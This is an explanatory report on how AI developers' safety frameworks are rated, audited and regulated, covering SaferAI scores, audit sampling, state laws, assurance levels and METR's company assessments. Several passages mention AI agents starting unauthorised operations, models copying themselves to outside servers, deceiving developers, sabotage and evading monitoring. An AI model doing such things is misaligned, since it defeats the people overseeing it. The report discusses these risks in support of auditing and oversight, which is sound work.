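Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rating covers. They read only the frameworks, and Meta's had more explicit commitments on risk modelling and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two ratings also count safety research and system cards, which don't raise a company's score at SaferAI.

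This is probably true but cannot be the whole explanation, because the experts also preferred Google DeepMind in the index's domain for frameworks alone, where they gave it a C and Meta a C-. That domain's indicators follow SaferAI's, and SaferAI helped supply the evidence. Some of the documents had changed in the meantime, and the experts were free to weigh them differently. One expert praised Meta's threat modelling but thought its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. Informed people can evidently read much the same material and disagree about which framework is better.

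Both ratings put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and give xAI low marks. This agreement is some evidence that the marks aren't arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI are the safest companies, since both groups of raters read material from the same companies and may have been influenced by the same passages.

### Promises at face value

Suppose SaferAI rated Alder and Birch after each rewrote its safety framework. Birch promises that trained staff will answer every alarm within an hour and that it will test the alarm weekly. Alder, on its lawyers' advice, writes only that it "may take appropriate measures" in response to incidents. Birch would get the higher rating, even though its alarms still go to a former employee's mailbox.

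Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrate a company that has strong internal practices but publishes little, and overrate one that makes detailed commitments but doesn't keep them. They add that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without an independent audit.

The researchers gave the chipmaker NVIDIA, for example, 75 per cent on procedures for handling incidents, partly for a commitment to "regular safety drills". This was the highest mark of the 12 companies, and Google DeepMind got 0. NVIDIA would have received the same mark whether or not it had ever held a drill. The researchers also found that on 16 of the 65 criteria the best mark went to a company outside the five with the most capable models. They suggest that the leading companies could learn from the others, or that ambitious promises are easier to publish when a company faces less pressure to carry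 them out.

The method also records only whether the framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A company can define a clear threshold for dangerous capabilities but set it so high that a dangerous model falls below it. It can promise an outside audit but choose an auditor who knows little about AI. Anthropic got 75 per cent for its commitment to outside reviews, even though its policy limited those reviews to whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

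SaferAI has a decent answer to the complaint that it underrates companies that publish little. It chose practices it thinks developers ought to publish, so it considers silence a failing in itself. A customer cannot rely on a safeguard she has no way of knowing about. But this argument concerns what companies owe the public, and it gives no reason to think that Alder would be slow to respond to an alarm.

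### Checking promises against conduct

The obvious remedy is to check whether companies do what they promised. The most thorough check covers an older set of promises, which AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Those promises dealt with eight subjects, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and sharing information about risks.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator required. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately, and the whole group settled the disagreements. The two agreed in 76 per cent of cases, compared with the roughly 50 per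 cent expected if each had given points at random to about half the cases. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest, with 4, though Apple had signed a year after the first group. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

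Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92 per cent. Many got those points without doing anything, because they don't make models that produce sound or images. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted those steps.

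A company earned a point only if it did something and published evidence of it, so these figures are not the share of promises that companies kept. The 17 per cent for protecting model weights could mean that companies took a sixth of the required measures and documented all of them, or that they took every measure and documented a sixth. Companies have good reasons for secrecy about security, and the researchers concede that detailed disclosure could undermine the protection. They also concede that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly.

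Some scores may also be too high. The researchers used only what companies had deliberately disclosed, excluding leaks and press reports, partly so that companies would control their own scores. This made the comparison fairer, but it also meant that a false claim in a company's blog post could earn a point. The study also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did, since a company may have tested its models before the White House asked.

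A year after the first companies signed, *MIT Technology Review* asked them directly about their progress. Six of the seven replied, and the magazine found more progress on testing and labelling than on sharing information and reporting to the public. Companies can tell a journalist things they haven't published, but their answers are still self-reported.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been kept, and that companies report on each one, for instance after six months. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made the next major set of commitments in September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, from the Center for AI Safety, lists four commitments: internal controls, a team to oversee them, an independent assessment by an outside party, and a board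 committee to receive the reports. The outside assessment is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, but if the reports go only to the board, researchers who rely on public documents will still have trouble telling whether the companies kept their commitments.

### The missing model card

Outsiders can sometimes be certain that a company has broken a commitment. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card (also called a system card), and anyone could check that the document was missing.

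This case was easy to detect because xAI had promised to publish something. If it had promised to test an alarm every week and then stopped, nobody outside the company would have known. Known broken promises will therefore mostly involve missing documents, which doesn't mean that companies are better at keeping their other promises. The missing card could not lower xAI's mark in SaferAI's study because the researchers assessed only frameworks. They mention the missing card as an example of what their method cannot detect.

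### What ratings are good for

Ratings still help outsiders, most simply by letting them compare developers. A developer can less easily call a commitment impractical once a rating shows that a competitor has made it. Anthropic, for example, had promised to protect staff who report breaches of its policy from retaliation, so other companies can hardly say that such a promise is impossible.

Ratings may also push companies to improve, though the evidence is thin. Stelling and colleagues write that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators. Of the four works they cite, two are about what attracts job applicants and one is about contraceptive use among Nigerian adolescents, presumably cited by mistake. Better evidence comes from Kogen's study of a long-running index of how technology companies respect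 users' rights. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Kogen drew on internal documents and interviews and found that the index gave social movements information they could use. In the AI Safety Index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, and reviewers credited it with a more detailed framework, but nobody has shown that the index caused the change.

The clearest benefit of regular scoring is that it exposes changes a casual reader would miss. Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it stated only that it "may" give outside testers and government agencies fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils involved in safety decisions with the phrase "appropriate governance function". SaferAI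 lowered both companies' marks on the relevant criteria. This gives people a reason to ask why the frameworks changed, though SaferAI notes that the companies may have changed only the documents, or may have learned that the old commitments were badly designed.

Companies may write their frameworks to get a high rating. SaferAI publishes suggestions for improvement on every criterion, so Birch could copy the best provision for each one and score 54 per cent, well ahead of every real company in the study, without changing anything else. Ratings can therefore encourage isomorphic mimicry, as certificates do. A California law partly counters this by allowing the state to fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which discourages companies from making promises they don't intend to keep. But the law also gives honest companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will", which would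 lower their SaferAI rating.

### The defence of imperfect frameworks

Perhaps the raters expect too much of these documents. Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework can help a company learn how to manage risks that are new to everyone, and can also let outsiders hold the company to account. Loose wording and frequent revision are sensible for learning but bad for accountability. They conclude that current frameworks are better suited to learning.

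Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has defended imperfect frameworks on similar grounds. Stelling and colleagues cite his February 2026 post about version 3 of Anthropic's policy for the view that flexibility is valuable at this stage and that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. Suppose Alder promised two years ago to stop training any model that passed a certain biology test, and its scientists have since found that the test is too easy to indicate any danger. If a model passed now, Alder would have to stop training it even though nobody there thought this necessary. The people who run the test would be under pressure to find that the model had failed, and Alder would end up with worse information about its own models. Under a looser rule, they could report the pass honestly and then argue about what it means.

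But a looser rule would also let Alder explain away a pass that did indicate danger, most likely just after a competitor released something impressive. Karnofsky probably knows better than any outside rater how rigid rules work in practice. He also works for the company whose policy he is defending, which is a reason to want someone else to check his argument, though it doesn't make him wrong.

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, long enough ago to ask what the company has learned from it. The best public evidence would be an explanation of each change. Anthropic explained version 3 at length, including why it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, whereas Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Publishing reasons at least lets outsiders dispute them, as one reviewer for the AI Safety Index did in writing that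 Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

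## How auditors test whether a safeguard works in practice

Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy don't show whether its staff had carried out the old one. Financial auditors face a similar problem. A company's accounts are only as reliable as its daily routines for recording payments, and investors cannot watch those routines, so auditors check them on the investors' behalf. In the United States, auditors of listed companies do this under rules from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Much of their method applies to AI safeguards, though it works best for errors that are common and mostly small.

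### Design and operation

PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing these routines, distinguishes design effectiveness, whether a safeguard would achieve its purpose if staff carried it out as written, from operating effectiveness, whether staff did carry it out and it worked throughout a period. Both also require the people responsible to have the authority and competence to do the job. An alarm procedure would therefore fail the audit if the engineer on duty followed every step but lacked permission to cut the connection.

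Birch's alarm may be well designed, since a message to a competent employee with the right access could stop a model within an hour. But the alarm stopped operating the day that employee left. A badly designed safeguard can also operate exactly as written. Suppose Alder requires two people to sign before a model gets internet access, but lets one sign for an absent colleague. Staff could follow this rule perfectly all year, and one careless engineer could still connect a dangerous model.

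The same distinction appears in SOC 2 reports, which accountants write about how a service company protects its customers' data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the safeguards on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six or twelve months. If an accountant wrote a Type 1 report on Birch on 1 March and the employee left on 2 March, the report would be accurate but useless by April. A Type 2 report for March to August should reveal the problem if the accountant checked who received alarms during those months.

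*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) notes that technology companies commonly advertise that they have passed SOC 2 but show the report only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. A customer who sees the label should at least ask whether the report was Type 1 or Type 2.

### Four ways to check one promise

Suppose Alder's framework promises that "every model is tested before internal use". An auditor can't check this until she knows whether a half-trained version counts as a model, whether internal use begins when one researcher opens the model or when 500 employees can, and whether a test that crashed halfway counts as a test. Homewood and colleagues use the term "operationalisation" for turning a broad commitment into something a reviewer can observe and score. Alder and the auditor might agree, for example, that every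 version needs complete results from a named set of tests before anyone outside the team that trained it gets access.

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of check by how much evidence they ordinarily give, from least to most: asking people, observing them, inspecting records, and repeating the procedure.

Asking staff is the quickest method. But a head of testing may sincerely tell the auditor that her team tests every model and be wrong, because she knows only about the models people send her. The PCAOB does not accept asking alone as sufficient evidence that a safeguard works. Homewood and colleagues also list reasons why employees might keep quiet, such as fear of retaliation, doubt that speaking up would change anything, and the money they stand to make if the company does well. Asking can still be a very good way to find out that a safeguard doesn't work. If a junior engineer admits that her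 team skipped the tests in March, the auditor may need only one log entry to confirm it. The PCAOB likewise requires less evidence to conclude that a safeguard is failing than to conclude that it is effective.

In an observation, the auditor watches staff test the next model and then open access to it. She can see whether the steps are practical and who actually makes the decision. However, she sees only one case, and everyone knows she is there. Homewood and colleagues cite research that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and they count this as a benefit of outside reviews. But it also makes an observation a less reliable guide to what happens during the rest of the year.

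Records let an auditor check the months she did not observe. To check whether Alder tests models before staff use them, she should pick 25 models from the server logs that staff used and look for a complete test result for each, dated before that use. If she started from the test reports, she would miss untested models, because they have no reports. She also needs some reason to believe that the logs are complete, for instance because they match Alder's bills for computing. Dates that the system recorded are better evidence than dates an employee typed in, since he could have typed them the night before the audit.

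To repeat the procedure, the auditor takes a stored copy of a model and runs the tests herself. If Alder's report gives the model a score of 12 per cent on a dangerous task and she gets 40, Alder tested the model, but badly. A small difference would mean little, because a model's answers vary from run to run. She could also run a small drill by registering a harmless dummy model with no test results and requesting access to it. If the system grants access, the promise to test models first depends on people remembering to keep it. Repetition gives the strongest evidence, but it is expensive, and Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors may lack the expertise and computing power for many technical tests.

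Before choosing what to test, auditors often do a walkthrough, following a single transaction from beginning to end and questioning the staff at each step. At Alder, the auditor would follow one model from the end of training to its first user. She might learn that researchers sometimes copy a new model to their own machines, which bypasses both the tests and the log she had planned to sample.

Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's sources differently, into four tiers:

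- Structural sources show how a company intends to govern itself, such as organisation charts and board minutes.
- Procedural sources show how it puts those intentions into practice, such as process documents and approval emails.
- Operational sources show daily work, and include staff interviews and walkthroughs.
- Technical sources come from the models and the systems around them, such as logs, test results and the reviewer's own tests.

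Homewood and colleagues rank staff interviews above process documents, while PCAOB ranks asking people questions last. The rankings differ because Homewood and colleagues order sources by how close they are to the work, and PCAOB orders checks by how much proof they usually supply. An auditor may do best to learn about Birch's mailbox from the night engineer and then use the mail server's records to prove that nobody reads it.

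Homewood and colleagues describe a "minimalist" review that uses only structural sources, and they acknowledge that it may miss failures to comply. A company that passed such a review could truthfully announce that it had passed a third-party compliance review, even if the reviewer had never looked at a log.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor picks 25 models at random from Alder's logs and finds that Alder tested all of them in time. Alder may still have failed to test some of the others in time, and the auditor can use simple probability to calculate a limit on how many.

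Let p be the share of models that Alder fails to test in time. The chance that one randomly chosen model passes the check is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent ones all pass is (1 − p)^n. The auditor then looks for the failure rate at which a clean sample would have had only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an auditor tests a safeguard on n cases and finds no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 11 per cent for 25 cases, 5 per cent for 60, and 1 per cent for 300. Dividing 3 by n closely approximates this bound unless the sample is small.

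Twenty-five clean records are therefore compatible with a company that skips the tests for one model in nine, though they don't make such a high rate likely. An auditor who used this method many times would set the upper bound on the skip rate too low in at most 5 per cent of cases. If one of the 25 models had failed the check, the bound would rise to about 18 per cent.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, and Alder could easily violate them:

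- The auditor must sample at random from all the models. The formula gives no information about the ones researchers copied to their own machines.
- Failures must be independent. If Alder skips tests only in the week before a big launch, 25 models from a quiet month are closer to one observation than to 25.
- The failure rate must stay the same if the result is to apply to next year. PCAOB treats a change in key personnel as a factor that can make a safeguard riskier, and Alder's main engineer resigned in June.
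- The auditor must recognise a failure when she sees one. A test report full of zeros because the software crashed may look like an excellent result.

If Alder had put only eight models into internal use all year, the auditor could check all eight and know for certain what happened, without the formula. But if she wanted to estimate the routine's future reliability, eight clean cases would give an upper bound of 31 per cent on its failure rate.

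These limits matter less in accounting, where one missed error is often small. The PCAOB accepts that a safeguard can be effective without working every time. MINT Research, a digest of AI research, quotes Anthropic as admitting that its checks on the training environments for one model "did not catch every problematic environment" in time. Whether those misses are tolerable depends on what the model learned from the missed environments, and a failure rate does not measure that.

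For rare and severe harm, sampling is weak evidence even when the assumptions hold. To show with the same confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 times, an auditor would need about 3,000 cases with no failures. Cases also differ in importance. Alder is probably most tempted to rush its most capable model into use, so the only test it skips in a year may be the most important one. The auditor also can't multiply the bounds for two safeguards, such as 5 per cent each to get 0.25 per cent for both failing, unless the safeguards fail independently. If both depend on the same list of models, one missing entry makes both fail.

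PCAOB requires more evidence as the risk attached to a safeguard rises. For the most dangerous models, the auditor should therefore check every case instead of a sample, and ask how the safeguard could fail, even if it never has. A lock that blocks access to any model without test results would help, because it works the same way on a busy day. The auditor would still have to find out who can switch it off. PCAOB also judges how serious a weakness is by the harm it could reasonably allow, whether or not any harm has occurred. By that rule, Birch's mailbox was a serious weakness from the day the employee left, even if no alarm had gone off yet.

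### Full compliance with a weak framework

The discussion so far has assumed that Alder's promise was worth keeping. A company can do everything it promised and still have inadequate safeguards, as Birch would if it tested its alarm every Friday without checking who opens the message. Homewood and colleagues therefore distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which examine both the framework and how the company applies it. Adequacy is a broader form of design effectiveness, because each safeguard in a framework might work as intended while the framework omits a whole category of danger.

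Suppose Birch's framework promises to test every model for knowledge of biological weapons before internal use, and to have senior management "consider appropriate measures" if a model scores above 80 per cent. The test is a quiz of 20 questions. An auditor samples 60 models and finds a quiz result for each. One model scored 95 per cent, and the minutes show that management met for ten minutes, considered appropriate measures and took none. Birch has complied fully with its framework, so the auditor can't report a violation.

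Homewood and colleagues warn that a review can become a box-ticking exercise when commitments are so vague that almost any behaviour satisfies them. They recommend conditional commitments that specify what will trigger an action, and they suggest asking reviewers to list the promises that were too vague to check. In Birch's case, such a list would be more useful than the verdict.

More precise commitments solve only part of the problem. Homewood and colleagues propose that companies break each promise into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. Their invented example is the objective of keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The five controls are two named monitors, an escalation procedure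 for the engineer on call, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. A company could have all five and still have an inaccurate safety case, because none of them involves comparing the case with what the model does.

As an alternative, Homewood and colleagues suggest grading how mature a company's processes are on a scale from one to five. Companies that use such scales often aim for level three. In their example, a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities, a company reaches level three by making forecasts consistently and using them in decisions. Tracking whether the forecasts were accurate begins only at level four, so a company could meet a level-three target with forecasts that are always wrong.

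The safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, commits signatories to assessing their framework at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer working. They must assess both whether the framework is adequate and whether they have adhered to it, including any failures and the reasons for them. This is a better assessment than a compliance review. But the company carries it out itself, and the managers who wrote a framework may find it hard to conclude that it was never good enough.

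### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's investigation for the government, concluded that leaking fuel had most likely reached a pipe carrying very hot air. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod that missed this danger, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have found the flaw and prevented the accident.

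Haddon-Cave described the work as essentially a paperwork exercise. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years. When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, and he found that it had not told the ministry how many hazards remained in either group. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read BAE Systems' reports.

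Someone who checked only whether the Nimrod had a safety case with an independent reviewer's approval would have answered yes. Fairly simple checks of adherence would have found trouble, such as counting the open hazards or asking the adviser which reports he had read. But these would not necessarily have led anyone to the pipe. BAE Systems could have closed every entry in the list and still have misjudged the one that mattered. An auditor would have had to compare the document with the aircraft:

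- How often do Nimrods leak fuel, according to the maintenance records, and where does the fuel run?
- On an aircraft in the hangar, can that fuel reach anything hot enough to ignite it?
- Where does the excess fuel go if a tank overfills during refuelling in the air?
- If a fire starts in that compartment, how will the crew find out, and can they put it out?

These questions are easy to write for someone who knows where the fire started. An auditor in 2004 could not have examined all of an aircraft's many compartments with equal care, but she could have started with the faults that the maintenance records showed to be common and asked what each might lead to. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have prompted people to look again.

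The 30 years of flying show the limits of a clean record. Three thousand flights without a fire would still be compatible with a rate of one fire per 1,000 flights. Engineers had also added the equipment for refuelling in the air long after designing the aircraft, so flights without refuelling were little evidence of the risk of a fire during it. An AI developer might make the same mistake if it gave its models new access to the internet and then cited the previous two years without an escape.

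The equivalent test at Alder would be quite short. If its safety case relies on a network block that stops models from sending files outside, the auditor should ask an engineer to try sending a harmless file out from the environment where the model runs. The engineer should test the system in use that day, since the safety case may describe a version that is a year old.

### What the law requires

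Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, and each makes a company's own framework binding. The laws apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes legal duties, and companies can show they meet them by following the voluntary Code of Practice.

| Law | Document | Adherence | Result |
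|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | Framework, and a report with each new model | Duty to follow one's own framework | No required level of safety |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same | No required level of safety |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from January 2028 | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report | The same, with an independent audit every year | No required level of safety |
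| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office | Signatories commit to following their framework | Duty to reduce severe risks; signatories decide what is acceptable |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security and incident response. The law does not set the thresholds. It also bans materially false statements by the developer about whether it follows its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as a large developer.

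The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses much the same words, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the act also gives a new state office the power to make rules, so the duties could become more specific. An earlier version came closer to requiring a result because it would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text has no such ban.

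Of the three states, only Illinois requires someone outside the company to check adherence. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other states' laws. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits, but not until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

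The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail. That assessment includes whether the developer has named senior people to carry out the framework and given them enough power, which resembles the PCAOB's condition about authority. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and explain her methods, but the Act does not state whether she must test how safeguards operated over the whole year, as in a Type 2 report. It gives her access to all "materials" she reasonably needs but does not mention a right to run tests on the developer's systems. The extent of testing will depend largely on what the first auditors ask for in 2028.

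All three states also let a developer change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Birch were about to break a promise, it could therefore replace that promise with a weaker one and comply with the weaker one instead. An auditor would have to establish which version applied on each day of the year.

The deadlines for reporting incidents look more like requirements to achieve a result. Developers have 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. However, the period starts only when the company discovers the incident or learns enough to believe that one has occurred, so Birch could argue that it had not started while the alarm sat in a mailbox nobody read. The laws also require developers to report most losses of control only if somebody dies or is injured. If a model copied itself to an outside server without hurting anyone,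 the company might not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the company in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

European law comes closest to requiring a safety outcome. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm across the EU, and to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter also commit to going ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they choose but must justify. The Code also provides for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, but they test the model and could find that it behaves well in every test without learning who at the company monitors the alarms.

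## Outside assessors, their access and their independence

An assessor who wants to find out who monitors the alarms needs the duty rota, the mail server's logs and an hour with the night engineer, which only the company can provide. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 most outside evaluators of AI could use a model only as an ordinary customer would, by sending it questions and studying the answers. A few got more access, usually under confidential contracts, and the developer could strongly influence when they worked, what they examined and what they published.

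Developers could publish more, but some information assessors need, such as the details of a company's security, should stay secret. Other industries let auditors see secret information and publish only their conclusions, and Brundage and colleagues want the same for AI.

They also argue that inside access helps prevent "abstraction errors," in which an assessor is right about everything she examined but wrong about the company. She might test the chatbot that Alder sells while its researchers use a stronger model with fewer restrictions, or test a model in March and not hear that Alder connected it to a new tool in April. Two systems that are harmless separately may be dangerous when Alder combines them, and a well-guarded public service may run beside a poorly guarded store of model weights. An assessor who sees only what Alder shows her cannot rule out any of these problems. With Alder's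 computing records, she could at least notice a large training run that nobody had mentioned.

The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. All three organisations assess AI developers and would probably get more work if the paper's proposals succeeded. That is a reason to check how the paper describes the weaknesses of cheap audits, but those weaknesses are easy to confirm with an example like Birch.

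### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion. Each level gives auditors the access of the level below, plus more. The researchers call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; an organisation chart; the company's own statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
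| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internal workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and past incidents; interviews across several departments | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; continuous monitoring; internal messages about safety; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year |
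| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering; inspections of buildings at short notice; several independent audit teams | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose Birch commissioned an audit at each level. At AAL-1, the auditor could find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring conflicts between Birch's policy and its other documents. She would miss the problem with the alarm mailbox, because Birch's documents all give the same address and she would take the company's statements largely at face value. She would also miss abilities that appear only under more skilful testing, and any model that Birch did not mention.

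Brundage and colleagues consider METR's review of a 2025 Anthropic report to be one of the first audits at this level. Anthropic argued in the report that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low. It supplied drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR still had to assume that the company gave many of its answers in good faith, and it acknowledged that a developer could have gamed the process.

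At AAL-2, the auditor would rely mainly on evidence she collected herself. She would repeat some of Birch's tests, read the records of its release decisions and ask staff what happens in practice. This can reveal carelessness, cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice. The mailbox is one such gap. She would probably find it if she looked at alarms, but she might miss it if she spent her months on release decisions instead. She would also assume that Birch was not actively deceiving her.

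An AAL-3 auditor would still be there when the employee left. She could uncover most attempts at concealment and any large undisclosed training run. She could still miss very sophisticated deception, such as Birch tampering with the monitoring she relied on or several parties colluding. AAL-4 is meant for a company or state with plenty of money and a strong wish to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that it may one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Even an AAL-4 auditor could miss a completely new method of cheating.

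In January 2026, they recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon.

Nobody at Birch is hiding anything, so AAL-2 access should usually be enough to find failures like the one with its mailbox. The higher levels mostly add protection against lies, but they also give auditors more time, which matters even at an honest company. An AAL-2 auditor would miss a resignation that happened after her audit ended, while a junior assistant who triggered the alarm once a month would notice within weeks. The levels tie deep access to long engagements, but a company could buy frequent, shallow checks of its most important safeguards for much less than an AAL-3 audit.

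### A pilot at four companies

METR is a non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. It had usually assessed individual models around the time of their release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it tried assessing companies instead. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered the four weeks to 16 March.

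Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked the companies which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote a public report on the industry. It organised the evidence under means (what harmful actions AI agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

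Separating assessment from model releases is probably the pilot's most useful innovation. A model can do damage inside a company months before its release, so an assessment tied to releases would come too late. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But when METR (2026) later evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of what METR published. An assessor's independence can therefore differ between contracts, even with the same company in the same year.

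METR disclosed that any company could silently withdraw from the pilot, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing its private report, and the four that stayed may be those with the least to hide.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR promised to flag a redaction only if it considered the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor central to the assessment. It explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests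 that they are wrong. But a customer cannot learn from the public report whether one of the four companies is worse than the others at monitoring its agents.

METR can disagree with a company in public. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. After seeing non-public material, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The risk may still have been low, but someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known that an informed outsider found the argument unconvincing.

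### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to internal systems, records and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic invited its evaluators, who lack the state authority that bank examiners have.

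Six days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic announced that its first partner, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had also given six METR employees office space, company hardware and internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic describes a three-tier scheme for Anthropic's other partners, which include Accenture and SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks.

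OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, Transluce builds tools for examining model behaviour, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI also published protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and disclosure.

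| Developer and assessor | Question | Records and staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Accenture | Are models and safeguards sound, and does Anthropic keep its safety commitments? | Access "comparable to an employee's", including conversations with staff | Can report incidents and inform the public |
| Anthropic, METR | How large are the risks, and how does Anthropic manage them? | Internal tools; Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance |
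| OpenAI, Apollo | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and training records; approved staff | Two reports; limits on using what employees say |
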